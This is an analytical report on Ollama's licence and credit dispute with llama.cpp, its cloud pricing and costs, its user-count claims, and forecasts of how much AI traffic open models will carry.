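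In early 2024, a user complained in GitHub issue #3185 that the Ollama program people download lacked llama.cpp's license notice, although Ollama's public code included it. According to Sleeping Robots, the maintainers did not reply for more than 400 days. A FOSS United forum post named after the issue, *Ollama doesn't distribute notice licenses in its release artifacts*, asked open-source supporters to respond.

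Programmers disagreed about whether this broke the licence. In a long Hacker News argument from May 2025, mirrored on Frontpage, Ollama's defenders pointed out that the licence doesn't explicitly mention compiled programs, that no court had settled the question, and that many small projects leave the notice out. Others replied that a compiled program is plainly a copy of the software, and that large companies take care to include such notices, with entire menus for them on game consoles and phones.

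The critics' reading of the licence is stronger, since "all copies" is broad and nothing in the licence exempts compiled ones. The breach, if it was one, did little practical harm, and no lawsuit appears to have followed. But several commenters noted that Ollama could have fixed it by adding a text file, so its long silence is hard to excuse.

The argument over credit was more about courtesy than law. In April 2024 another user opened issue #3697, asking Ollama to acknowledge llama.cpp, and within hours someone suggested a change, #3700. Sleeping Robots quotes the maintainers as replying that they spent "a large chunk of time fixing and patching" llama.cpp for their users and would move over time to "more systematically built engines". Chiang eventually added one line at the bottom of the project's front page, naming llama.cpp and its founder.

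Ollama has since given more credit to others. It thanked the GGML team when it introduced its own engine in 2025, and it thanked Gerganov and llama.cpp's maintainers by name when it announced version 0.30. That announcement doesn't mention the missing notice, and it is unclear whether Ollama's downloads now include it. A change to llama.cpp's code, *common : add --license to display embedded licenses*, has made including it easier by putting the licences inside the compiled program, so nobody has to distribute separate files.

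It is unfair to Ollama's engineers to call it a mere wrapper around other people's work, as critics often do. One engineer wrote on Hacker News (2025) that they had worked directly with Google on the text part of Gemma 3 and had not based their code on llama.cpp's. But the engine they were building had serious problems. Sleeping Robots lists crashes, faults with images and trouble running gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and says Gerganov traced some problems to Ollama's changes to GGML. The post is one-sided, but Ollama's return to llama.cpp a year later suggests the critics were largely right about the engine.

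They also complain about missing features. Issue #11772, for example, is a request for selective offloading, which helps a mixture-of-experts model run on a small graphics card. The card holds the parts of the model that every token uses, and ordinary memory holds the experts. Each token needs only a few experts, so the computer reads less from the slower memory than the model's size suggests. In the July discussion, a commenter said the request had gone unmet for a year, while llama.cpp ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop this way at 40 tokens a second.

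That speed is plausible, since a laptop reading all 1.7 GB per token from ordinary memory at 80 GB a second could generate up to about 47 tokens a second. The commenter also said Ollama would be "simply unusable" for the same job. That is probably an exaggeration, because Ollama splits the model more crudely but doesn't read every expert either. The feature should be easier to add to Ollama now that llama.cpp does the calculations.

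Ollama's supporters reply that making software easy to use is a real contribution. Several people on Hacker News had avoided llama.cpp because its name made it sound like a library for C++ programmers, or because they couldn't work out which of many similar files to download. Ollama gave them a working model with one command. One commenter compared Ollama to Docker, which made an older container technology convenient.

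This is a good defence of the product, but it doesn't justify the missing notice or the grudging credit. Ollama's lead in convenience has shrunk. llama.cpp now has a web chat page, can switch between models, and can download one from Hugging Face with a single command. One of Ollama's defenders says llama.cpp copied many of these features from Ollama.

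## How does the company earn money from free software?

Ollama gives away its program and charges for computing power. People who run models on their own machines pay nothing. Those who want a model too big for their machine can use Ollama's cloud, which has a free allowance and two paid plans.

Many companies sell hosted versions of free software. ClickHouse, whose chief executive is one of Ollama's backers, does this with a database. But a company with good engineers can run a free database on ordinary servers instead of paying for the hosted version. Few of Ollama's users own a machine that could run the largest open models, so they have a stronger reason to pay for hosting.

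Ollama may also earn money from its partnerships. The Next Web describes it as a distribution partner for model developers and for the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, an arrangement that gives Ollama's users new models on the day of release. The founders' funding announcement doesn't mention any payments from these partners.

### One command, two places

To run a model in the cloud instead of locally, the user only changes the suffix in the command, as in `ollama run gemma4:cloud`. The Ollama server on the user's computer then passes the prompt to a data centre and returns the reply. The user needs an account but doesn't have to download the model.

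Other programs can switch to the cloud just as easily. If a chat program already sends requests to Ollama, its developer only has to change the model's name to move from a local model with 7 billion parameters to a cloud model with 400 billion, as SiliconANGLE points out. Developers can also call the cloud directly with an API key, without installing anything.

Ollama's local and cloud models aren't fully interchangeable. According to *Cloud*, the service's documentation in November 2026, cloud models don't support structured outputs, a feature that forces a reply into a fixed format, such as a list of named fields. A program that relies on this feature may fail when its developer switches it to the cloud.

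The founders promise "seamless hybrid inference" but don't define it. The simplest form already exists, since users can send some requests to a local model and others to the cloud, as Tunguz does. "Seamless" suggests that the software would eventually choose between them, perhaps keeping easy steps on the laptop and sending hard ones to a data centre. That would be convenient, but users would need to know when a prompt was about to leave their machine. For now they choose the model by name, and anyone who wants to be certain that prompts stay local can turn off the cloud features.

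### The plans

Ollama's *Pricing* sets out three plans. They cover cloud use only, since local use is unlimited.

| Plan | Price | Cloud models at once | Cloud usage | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | "Light" | Chatting, trying larger models |
| Pro | $20 a month or $200 a year | 3 | 50 times Free | Coding, deep research |
| Max | $100 a month | 10 | 5 times Pro | Agents that run continuously |

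These details come from a copy of the page saved in April 2026. They were still correct on 7 November, when the software comparison site Toolradar last checked them for its listing *Ollama v0.19*.

Each plan has one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every seven days. Ollama emails users when they reach 90% of a limit. If a user sends requests to more models at once than the plan allows, the extra requests wait in a queue, and Ollama rejects them if the queue is full.

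Ollama doesn't say how much usage the Free plan includes, so a customer can't tell what "50 times Free" means before trying it. Max costs five times as much as Pro and includes five times the usage, so heavy users get no bulk discount. The main benefit of Max for them is running more models at once.

The January 2026 version of the pricing page was even vaguer, giving no multiples and describing the limits as "designed to prevent abuse, not slow you down". It also said team and enterprise plans were coming soon, but in November Toolradar still listed only the three individual plans.

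Ollama says it never logs or trains on prompts or responses. The computers it uses are mainly in the United States, but it may send requests to Europe or Singapore when it needs more capacity. Some of the computers belong to other companies in Nvidia's network of cloud providers, and Ollama says it requires these companies not to log, keep or train on customers' data.

Customers therefore have to trust both Ollama and a partner whose name they may not know. Even with "zero data retention", the cloud has to keep calculations derived from the customer's text in memory for a while after a reply, so that it can reuse them if the conversation continues. This is normal for such services, but a hospital or a bank would want to know how long the calculations are kept.

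### From GPU time to token prices

Ollama measures usage of its plans mainly by GPU time, which is how long a request occupies the graphics processors. GPU time depends on the size of the model and the length of the request. Most competitors count tokens instead.

In April 2026 Ollama said customers would soon be able to buy additional usage "at competitive per-token rates". By August, according to the price tracker CostBench, Pro and Max customers who used up their GPU time could draw on an "extra usage balance", but Ollama had not published the rates. By October, Ollama's *Cloud models* listed a price per million tokens for all 17 models in its cloud. ModelCompare (2026) shows similar prices in November for newer models, such as Muse Spark Open.

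Ollama almost certainly charges the token prices only for extra usage and still measures plan usage by GPU time. It announced the prices for extra usage, and the plans' terms didn't change when the prices appeared. The October list also gives each model a usage level from Low to Extra High, and these levels don't follow the prices. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is cheaper per token than GLM-5.3 but has a higher usage level. If the plans counted tokens at list prices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use up an allowance more slowly.

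Apify's *Ollama Account Usage Checker*, a tool that reads customers' account data, shows their session and weekly limits as percentages but also lists a cost for each model. That cost might cover only extra usage, or Ollama might be assigning a dollar value to all usage.

Anthropic has much the same arrangement for Claude. Its subscriptions have five-hour and weekly limits, and customers who reach them can buy credits to continue at Anthropic's standard token prices.

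Charging by graphics processor (GPU) time instead of by token shifts the risk of a slow request from Ollama to the customer. Suppose a GPU costs Ollama $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second for all users combined. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $0.83 per million. If a fault or a badly tuned engine halves the speed, the cost doubles to $1.67 per million. If Ollama charges $1.20 per million tokens, it goes from a profit to a loss, and the customer's bill stays the same. If it charges by GPU time, the plan's allowance still limits its costs, but the customer gets half as many tokens.

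A model also needs more processor time per token when the conversation is long. A GPU-time plan passes this cost on to the customer, while the host bears it under per-token pricing. But customers who pay per token can run up a large bill if a model gives needlessly long answers or an agent gets stuck in a loop. A subscriber in the same position hits a limit and has to wait.

Measuring usage in GPU time gives customers a share of any efficiency improvement. Ollama promises that they will "get more out of your plan over time" as hardware and models become more efficient. OpenAI has done the opposite with its $200 plan. *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that new subscriptions include less usage at the same price "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". Ollama's promise is more generous but hard to check, because the company could reduce the hidden allowance as its models got faster and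 customers would see no difference.

### What a job costs

Coding agents read far more than they write, because they resend the conversation at every step. Take a job with 10 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, which might be a few days of steady work with an agent. At Ollama's October prices, GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would cost:

**10 × $1.40 + 0.5 × $4.40 = $16.20**

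The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $1.75. The table compares them with some other models, before any discount for reusing earlier calculations.

| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.15 | $0.50 | $1.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $16.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $25.00 |
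| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $37.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $50.00 |

Inferse's *Models* lists the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September. The Gemini price is the one Google set for 1 December 2026, double the previous price, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese record of price changes.

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, though Kimi K3 costs 50% more than GPT-6.1 Sol. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that closed ones cost a median of 5.6 times as much. The ratio had not clearly changed since 2023. It overstates what a customer would save by switching, because the comparison doesn't match models by ability and many open models are small. A cheaper model can also cost more overall if it needs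 several attempts.

Ollama's plans face tougher competition from the closed companies' subscriptions. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) calls those subscriptions "highly subsidized" and links to the same writers' earlier estimate that a $200 Claude plan can consume $8,000 worth of tokens, or 40 times its price. At Ollama's list prices, $20 pays for about 1.2 of the example jobs on GLM-5.3 or 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash. A Pro plan probably includes more than that, but Ollama would need to be very generous to match Anthropic, and it has much less money to lose.

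The founders argue that avoiding the cloud altogether makes AI more affordable. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) gives the example of a $6,699 MacBook with 128 GB of memory and Apple's M5 Max chip, which can run OpenAI's largest open model, gpt-oss-120b, at up to 79 tokens a second.

At that speed, the laptop would take about 1.8 hours to write half a million tokens. Reading 10 million would take another 1.5 hours if it processed prompts at 1,851 tokens a second, the speed Ollama measured for a smaller model on a Mac. If the laptop used 150 watts and electricity cost $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, the job would use 0.49 kilowatt-hours and cost only about 9 cents.

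The laptop's purchase price matters much more. ModelIndex's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists the hosting company CloudGPU's prices for the same model as $0.135 per million input tokens and $0.54 per million output tokens, so the job costs $1.62 there. The laptop saves about $1.53 per job and would have to do nearly 4,400 jobs to pay for itself. That would take more than a year and a half running day and night, or about seven years of eight-hour working days.

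How long the laptop takes to pay for itself depends heavily on the comparison. Someone who needed a laptop anyway and paid $2,000 extra for the more powerful one would recover the extra in about six months of continuous use. Compared with paying $25 a job for GPT-6.1 Sol, a buyer would recover the full price in about five weeks, but only if gpt-oss-120b could do the work equally well, which is unlikely for hard tasks. A cheap computer is enough for some uses. According to CostBench, a machine that can run a model with 7 billion parameters, though slowly, costs $500 to $800.

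Memory has also become more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres are buying so much of it. This raises costs for cloud companies too, but they can spread those costs by serving many customers from one copy of a model. Each person who runs the model at home needs enough memory for a whole copy.

For most people, using a cheap open model in the cloud costs less than buying a computer to run one. Local models make financial sense for people who already own the hardware or keep it busy. Others may prefer them for privacy, or because nobody can withdraw them.

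### Prefix caching

Agents would cost much more to run without prefix caching. Like the saved states in Ollama's Mac engine, prefix caching means the model doesn't have to reprocess the same conversation at every step.

Ollama and the cloud company Together AI published a joint post about this on 16 November 2026. The Japanese site Local Model Watch summarises its central example. Suppose each turn adds one unit of text. Without a cache, the model processes one unit on the first turn, two on the second and so on, which comes to 55 units after 10 turns and 5,050 after 100. With a cache, it processes only the new unit each time, so 100 turns take 100 units. The work without a cache grows roughly with the square of the number of turns:

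**n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

The example is a calculation that assumes the cache never fails. In practice, the cache is easy to break because it works only up to the first token that differs from the saved prompt. If an agent puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the model has to process everything after it again on every turn. Adding a tool to a list at the top has the same effect. Changing how hard the model should think also does this with GLM-5.3-Flash, because that setting appears near the start of the prompt. The post recommends keeping the start of the prompt fixed and placing any changing content later in the prompt.

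The host must also send each request to the machine that holds the right cache and store caches while agents wait for their tools, usually by moving them from the graphics processor to ordinary memory. In a post on serving agents, vLLM (2026) explains that an engine has to move caches out between turns to keep many sessions running at once. NVIDIA reports a cache hit rate of 97.2% for a team of four agents using Anthropic's Opus model, but on a service that controlled the whole system. It warns that companies running open models on their own processors get none of this automatically.

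Caching can greatly reduce the bill. Cursor, a coding tool, charges 12% of the normal input price for cached tokens on one of its models, according to TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026). If Ollama offered the same discount and 90% of the example job's input came from the cache, the cost on GLM-5.3 would fall from $16.20 to about $5.10. Ollama promised "cache-aware pricing" in April, but its October price list has only one input price per model. Subscribers benefit regardless, because cached prompts take less GPU time.

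### How fast is the cloud growing?

The founders wrote in July that the number of tokens in Ollama's cloud had "more than doubled" every month on average. The cloud was about ten months old, and ten doublings would multiply the number by 1,024.

Growth like this is possible for a new service that starts from almost nothing. Ollama gave no starting figure, so readers can infer little from the claim about the size of the business. If the cloud handled 100 million tokens in its first month, ten doublings would bring it to about 102 billion a month. With the mix of input and output in the example job, those tokens would cost customers about $158,000 at GLM-5.3's prices or $17,000 at GLM-5.3-Flash's. If it started with a billion tokens, the figures would be ten times as high. Much of this use would fall within the free allowance or a flat monthly fee.

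"On average" is ambiguous too. Suppose the number of tokens grew tenfold in one month, perhaps because a popular model came out, and by 15% in each of the other nine. The monthly growth rates would average just over 100%, which counts as more than doubling, but the number of tokens would have grown only 35-fold over the ten months.

If Ollama counts every input token, including cached ones, the total could also rise quickly as the same customers moved from chatting to agents. An agent resends the earlier text at each turn, so a 100-turn session would add 5,050 units to the total for 100 units of new text. The cloud has very probably grown fast, since the founders made the claim publicly just after investors had examined the company. But the number of paying customers would be a much better measure of the business.

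### Competitors

SiliconANGLE names Together AI, Fireworks and Groq as Ollama's cloud competitors. All three charge per token, so a business can estimate a product's cost from the number of tokens it expects to use. Ollama's flat plans suit an individual developer who wants to know the monthly bill in advance.

The three companies also serve larger customers. Together AI sells cheaper processing for work that can wait, hardware reserved for one customer, and capacity with a contract that promises a certain standard of service. Fireworks offers custom models, and Groq designs its own chips, which produce text very quickly. Ollama says only that faster priority tiers "may be available in the future".

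Ollama's main advantage is that its cloud comes with a program developers already use, but competitors can copy part of this. Together now offers Together Link, which runs open models inside coding agents that developers already have, much as `ollama launch` does. Large internet companies are also entering the market. In *Powering the agents*, Cloudflare announced that it would host big open models, starting with Kimi K2.5, and show customers how many of their tokens came from the cache.

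Ollama isn't the cheapest host. The table compares what the example job costs at Ollama and at two smaller companies, using prices from September to November 2026.

| Model | Ollama | Other host |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $16.20 | $14.48 (Chutes) |
| Kimi K2.6 | $11.50 | $6.43 (Chutes) |
| MiniMax M3 | $7.20 | $3.37 (CloudGPU) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $3.60 | $3.24 (CloudGPU) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $1.75 | $1.58 (CloudGPU) |

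Ollama charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, the same prices as the model's developer, Z.ai, according to TokenPlans. Ollama seems to have adopted those prices instead of trying to beat them. The cheaper hosts may be slower or less reliable, or may use more heavily quantised copies of the model. Ollama says it runs models in the format their developers released, except that it may use faster formats such as NVFP4 on recent Nvidia hardware.

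These prices leave little room for large profits, since customers can easily move to another host of the same model. Ollama also rents at least some of its computing power, so its partners take a share of the revenue. It can still do well if developers will pay 10% more for convenience, but it will struggle to keep charging twice as much as a competitor as customers' bills grow.

### Has the paid cloud hurt the free tool?

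Around mid-2025, some of Ollama's fans complained that the paid cloud was drawing the company's attention away from the free project. They called this "enshittification", a word for online services getting worse as their owners try to make more money. According to The Next Web, Morgan and Fenton replied that the free desktop app had not changed and that the cloud offered models too big to run at home.

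Their second point is largely right. Of the 17 cloud models in the October list, 13 have no local version in Ollama's library, and most of those 13 are very large. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, needs about 570 GB of memory, according to Local Model Watch. The whole library has 245 models, according to the same list, so the great majority are still for local use.

Ollama has kept improving the free program since July. In November alone, it updated both of its local engines and enabled the Mac engine to handle several requests at once. It also added new local models, including Ripple Preview. This work brings in no money directly, and Ollama could have spent the time on its cloud service. TokenPlans, which tracks changes to AI subscriptions, recorded only one change to Ollama's plans in the 90 days to 20 September, and classed it as an improvement for customers.

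Still, the critics have a point about incentives. Ollama earns more when users choose the cloud, and a 14-person company has to choose which features to build. By July, users had waited a year for selective offloading, which helps large models run on small graphics cards and would let some people avoid paying for the cloud. There is no evidence that Ollama delayed the feature for that reason, and its change of engines could also explain the delay. It would be a clearer warning sign if Ollama reserved models that fit on a home computer for paying customers or limited local use. It had done neither by November.

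## What does the figure of nearly 9 million developers count?

Ollama doesn't explain in its announcements how it counts its users. The 8.9 million are most likely copies of the program that contacted Ollama's servers within a month, in which case the number of people is probably smaller.

### One number, several descriptions

The founders wrote in their funding announcement that Ollama was "serving 8.9 million developers", but gave no time period. Others filled in the missing details in different ways. The newest figure comes from *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, a Fortune article by Ollama's chief executive, Morgan (2026).

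| Source | Date in 2026 | Number | Description | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' announcement | 9 July | 8.9 million | Developers | Not stated |
| Tunguz | 9 July | More than 8.9 million | Developers | Not stated |
| The Next Web | July | 8.9 million | Developers | Each month |
| Scott | 20 July | Nearly 9 million | "Customers" and "users" | Since 2023 |
| Morgan | 19 November | About 10 million | Developers | Each month |

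The figure is probably a monthly count, because Morgan himself uses it that way. A monthly count leaves out people who tried Ollama once and gave up, who would be included in a total since 2023. Calling the developers "customers" suggests that they pay, and most don't. SiliconANGLE goes too far in saying that 8.9 million developers have used Ollama each month since its launch, because the number had doubled since January, according to The Next Web.

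Numbers like this easily change in the retelling. The founders' ten million Docker Desktop users became daily users in Scott's article.

### People, machines and installations

Ollama cannot easily count its users, because nobody needs an account to run a local model. But its servers receive a request when someone downloads a model or uses its cloud service, and the company could estimate the number of users from those requests, though any method of counting would have errors.

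| What the company counts | Why the count may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the program | People download it again for a new computer | A company can download it once and copy it to many computers |
| Active installations | One person may use several computers | Many people may share one server |
| Internet addresses | A laptop has one address at home and another at work | A whole office may share an address |
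| Accounts | One person may open several | Local users don't need one |
| Container downloads | Automated tests may fetch a new copy for every run | One container may serve a whole team |

Automated tests can distort a count the most. Many software teams test their program after every code change, often in a new container that they then delete. Suppose a developer has Ollama on two computers and works on a project whose tests install it 20 times each working day. That is one person and two computers, but more than 400 installations a month. Ten thousand such projects would produce about 4.2 million installations a month, nearly half of Ollama's figure.

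Ollama may well filter these out, for example by ignoring installations that last only a few minutes. Even then, a developer with a laptop and a desktop could count twice. If the average user had 1.5 installations, 8.9 million installations would mean 5.9 million people. Shared servers lead to an undercount, but probably a smaller one, since most people know Ollama as a program for a single computer.

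### How fast is the number growing?

If the number of monthly users doubled between January and July, it rose by about 4.45 million in about 26 weeks, or 171,000 a week. Two other growth claims are much higher. Tunguz writes that the number of developers is "growing by nearly one million every week", and The Next Web reports close to a million installs a week. Morgan gave Scott a much lower figure, saying that Ollama was adding 100,000 users a week.

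Tunguz's version is almost certainly a mistake, because at a million new developers a week, Ollama would have gone from zero to 8.9 million in about nine weeks. A short description attached to the same post gives the figure as "one million new installs each week", which agrees with The Next Web.

A million installs a week is compatible with a weekly gain of 171,000 monthly users, because some installs go to people's second computers or to automated tests, and some people try the program and stop. If every install brought in a new person, about 830,000 users would have had to leave each week, so second computers and automated tests probably explain much of the gap. The install figure probably leaves out updates, since those alone would come to about two million a week if every user updated the program once a month.

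The claim of 100,000 new users a week is harder to fit with the doubling. At that rate, Ollama would have added only 2.6 million users in 26 weeks, which would put the January figure at 6.3 million instead of 4.45 million. Both can be true if growth was fastest early in the year and had slowed by July, which is plausible because Morgan says open models became good enough for agents around January.

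Morgan's November figure also suggests a slowdown. The table shows the number Ollama would have reached 19 weeks after the funding announcement at each growth rate.

| Growth from 9 July | Monthly users by 19 November |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 a week | 27.9 million |
| 171,000 a week | 12.2 million |
| 100,000 a week | 10.8 million |
| 58,000 a week | 10 million |

"About 10 million" is a rounded figure, but even if the actual number was 10.5 million, growth would have been only 84,000 a week. The total grew by about 2.7% a week in the first half of the year and 0.6% a week afterwards. Ollama could still have been signing up 100,000 new users a week if others were leaving. Either way, growth in the following months was much slower than the doubling investors saw in July would suggest.

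### A fifth of the world's developers?

Some programmers don't believe the figure. In the July discussion on Hacker News, one commenter called it "contrived", pointing to an estimate that the world had 47.2 million developers. 8.9 million is 19% of that total, and the commenter thought even one in ten unlikely.

SlashData, a market research firm, estimated that there were 47.2 million developers worldwide in *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), and later raised the estimate to 48.4 million in *Global Developer Population* (2025). The firm combines employment statistics and activity on programming sites with its own surveys, each of which has more than 10,000 responses. Its estimate includes amateurs. Bilic Arar, in *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, gives SlashData's number of professionals as 36.5 million, and the figure of 8.9 million is 24% of that.

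Other researchers report much smaller totals. Evans Data's undated page *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* puts the number of developers at 27 million, of whom more than 17 million use AI in their work. By that count, Ollama would serve a third of all developers and about half of those who use AI. This seems too high for a tool that most people use to run models on their own hardware, so either Evans Data defines developers more narrowly or many of Ollama's users aren't developers.

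The percentages may also compare installations with people. SlashData deliberately avoids downloads, page views and internet addresses, because one developer can generate many of each, for instance by testing software on several machines. Ollama's figure probably relies on this kind of data.

Ollama doesn't require its users to be developers either. A lawyer who installs it to summarise documents privately would presumably be counted in the 8.9 million. AI coding tools have made the word "developer" even vaguer, since someone who can't program can now describe an app and have an agent write it. Another commenter on Hacker News joked that "everyone and their dog is a developer now", so 8.9 million seemed small.

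Survey firms face the same difficulty. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used to let people identify themselves as developers by profession in its annual survey. It dropped that option in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The closest group is now people who create code as a primary part of their job.

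### What do surveys and public counters show?

The best independent evidence is more than a year old. Stack Overflow (2025) surveyed developers on which tools they had used in the past year to build or coordinate AI agents. Ollama came first with 51.1%, ahead of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, with 32.9%.

Stack Overflow put the question only to people who said they used or developed agents in their work, and 3,758 of them answered. About 1,920 chose Ollama, which is about half of those who answered but roughly 4% of everyone who took the survey.

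The results still allow a rough estimate of how many developers worldwide have used Ollama. In another question, 31% of 31,877 respondents said they used agents at work. If Ollama was as popular with all of these agent users as with those who answered the question about tools, about 16% of developers had used it, or 7.5 million of SlashData's 47.2 million. If only the 1,920 respondents who said they used it had done so, the share falls to 6%, or 2.8 million.

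The true number could lie outside this range. The survey didn't let people who used Ollama without agents select it, and more people use Ollama in a year than in a month. Stack Overflow also recruits respondents mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so they aren't a random sample, as Our World in Data points out. But the estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the roughly 4.45 million monthly users that Ollama's growth claim implies for January 2026. This makes the company's figures believable, though it can't show whether the number doubled by July.

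More recent surveys are less helpful. Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the most popular agents, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026). But Ollama can run Claude Code with an open model, so a developer who names Claude Code may also be using Ollama.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports on a survey of about 1,400 developers, carried out with SlashData. Among developers who used either open or closed models, 79% used open ones, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models can run on many services besides Ollama. The survey also found that open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product or service, so many developers who try an open model evidently never build anything lasting with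 it.

Public counters measure interest more than use. On GitHub, where Ollama publishes its code, users can give a project a star, which works like a bookmark. Feedbagel's *Ollama raises $65M Series B as open-source AI tool reaches 8.9M monthly*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Ollama had 176,000 stars in July and nearly 17,000 forks, which are copies of the code that others can modify. By October Ollama's model library showed 182,800 stars, about 4% more. But people rarely remove a star when they stop using a program, and many users never visit GitHub.

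The library also counts downloads of each model, and in October it showed 26.8 million for Gemma 4 and 13.7 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gemma 4 alone had about three times as many downloads as Ollama had monthly users in July. One person may download several sizes of a model, or the same one on several computers, and automated tests may download it repeatedly. These are also Ollama's own numbers, so they can't independently confirm its user count. Automated tests may also inflate counts of container downloads, while internet scans find only servers whose owners have opened them to outsiders.

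### Who uses Ollama at 85% of the Fortune 500?

The founders say that "Ollama is used by 85% of the Fortune 500", or about 425 of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. In November Morgan wrote more precisely that these companies "have Ollama installed on desktops". This suggests that Ollama counts a company if it finds the program on employees' computers, whether or not the company has a contract or knows the program is there.

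Very few employees are enough to make such a claim true. Suppose one employee in 10,000 installs Ollama, independently of the others. The chance that a company with *n* employees has at least one user is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ**

If one in 10,000 employees used Ollama, a company with 20,000 employees would have an 86% chance of having at least one user. Five hundred such companies would have only about 1,000 users in total, yet Ollama could say that about 86% of the companies used it. Real companies vary in size, and a technology firm will have far more users than a chain of restaurants. Ollama surely has many more than 1,000 users in these companies, but the percentage would be much the same with only 1,000.

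The percentage also stayed at 85% from July to November, while the total number of users grew by about 12%. Ollama may not have updated the figure, or the remaining companies may block the program or employ few programmers. The number of companies with at least a hundred regular users would be a much better measure of how far Ollama has spread at work.

### What counts as an integration?

An integration is a program that can use Ollama to run its models, such as a chat app or a coding agent. SiliconANGLE reports more than 67,000 of them. Tunguz names four agents and adds "65,000 more applications & integrations", but the summary attached to the post gives 67,000. Neither source defines what it counts as an integration, which matters more than the small difference between the figures.

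The count of 67,000 integrations probably comes from an automated search, perhaps for public code that mentions Ollama, since checking that many by hand would be impractical. Such a search would find popular programs, but also students' exercises and abandoned projects. With 8.9 million users, the average would be about 133 users per integration, but a few popular programs probably account for most of the use.

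Programs that work with Ollama give it an advantage. One critic on Hacker News complained that tools such as Page Assist, a browser extension, work without setup only if the user has Ollama. To match this, a rival has to persuade the developers of such tools to support it too, or copy Ollama's way of answering requests.

### From users to paying customers

The figures above may all include a programmer at a large bank who runs a small model on a work laptop once a month and pays Ollama nothing. That programmer could count as a developer, an installation and part of the Fortune 500 claim.

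Morgan's article offers a little evidence of business use. A financial technology firm that works with Ollama had spent 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a closed model. After it moved most of its engineering work to open models, it cut its token costs by 30% within two weeks. Another customer, a large consumer AI company, had been spending more than $10 million on closed models. Morgan doesn't name either company or say how much they pay Ollama.

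Morgan also writes that Ollama's users process "trillions of tokens per day". Two trillion would average 200,000 a day for each of the 10 million monthly users. Most people need far fewer for chatting, but a coding agent can use that many in a few steps, so a small group of heavy users could account for most of the total.

If all two trillion tokens ran in Ollama's cloud, they would cost about $330,000 a day at GLM-5.3-Flash's list prices, assuming the example coding job's mix of input and output. If most run on users' own computers, those bring in no revenue, and Ollama would have to estimate their number because it doesn't see local prompts.

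## Will open models produce most AI tokens, as the investors predict?

Open models already produce most of the tokens on two services that publish their traffic, but those services attract people who like to switch models. Nobody has measured open models' share of all AI use, and their share of revenue is much smaller than their share of tokens.

### What Fenton predicted

In July 2026 Fenton said open models would generate "the supermajority of tokens within the next 18 to 24 months", as The Next Web quotes him, which means between January and July 2028. He didn't define "supermajority", but in politics it often means two-thirds, which is a reasonable working figure here.

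CNBC broadcast a bolder prediction the same month. According to Recall's *AI's Next Race* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the programme, open models could produce more than 90% of tokens over the same period, possibly by the end of 2026.

The forecast is also unclear about which tokens count. "Generate" suggests only models' output, but most public counts also include their input, which is far larger for agents. Open models' share of all tokens could therefore differ a lot from their share of output.

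Fenton's remark that open versus closed is "not an either/or" makes the forecast more modest than it sounds. Closed models could produce four times as many tokens in 2028 as in 2026, and Fenton would still be right if open models produced twice as many as closed models in 2028.

### The share on two gateways

The best public data come from gateways, services that pass developers' requests on to many models. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway and reports on its traffic every month. The August figures below come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and the rest come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

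| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

On 19 October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% for the first time. The earlier reports each covered the previous month, so this figure is probably for September.

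The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, far more than a few hobbyists would use. In the July data, Vercel counted only four developers as open, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. That leaves out models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so open models' true share was somewhat higher. The spending figures use list prices and ignore discounts. Vercel also has a commercial interest, because news that people are switching models helps it sell a service that makes switching easy.

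OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, is much larger, and handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of its nine most popular models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three, all American, processed 19 trillion.

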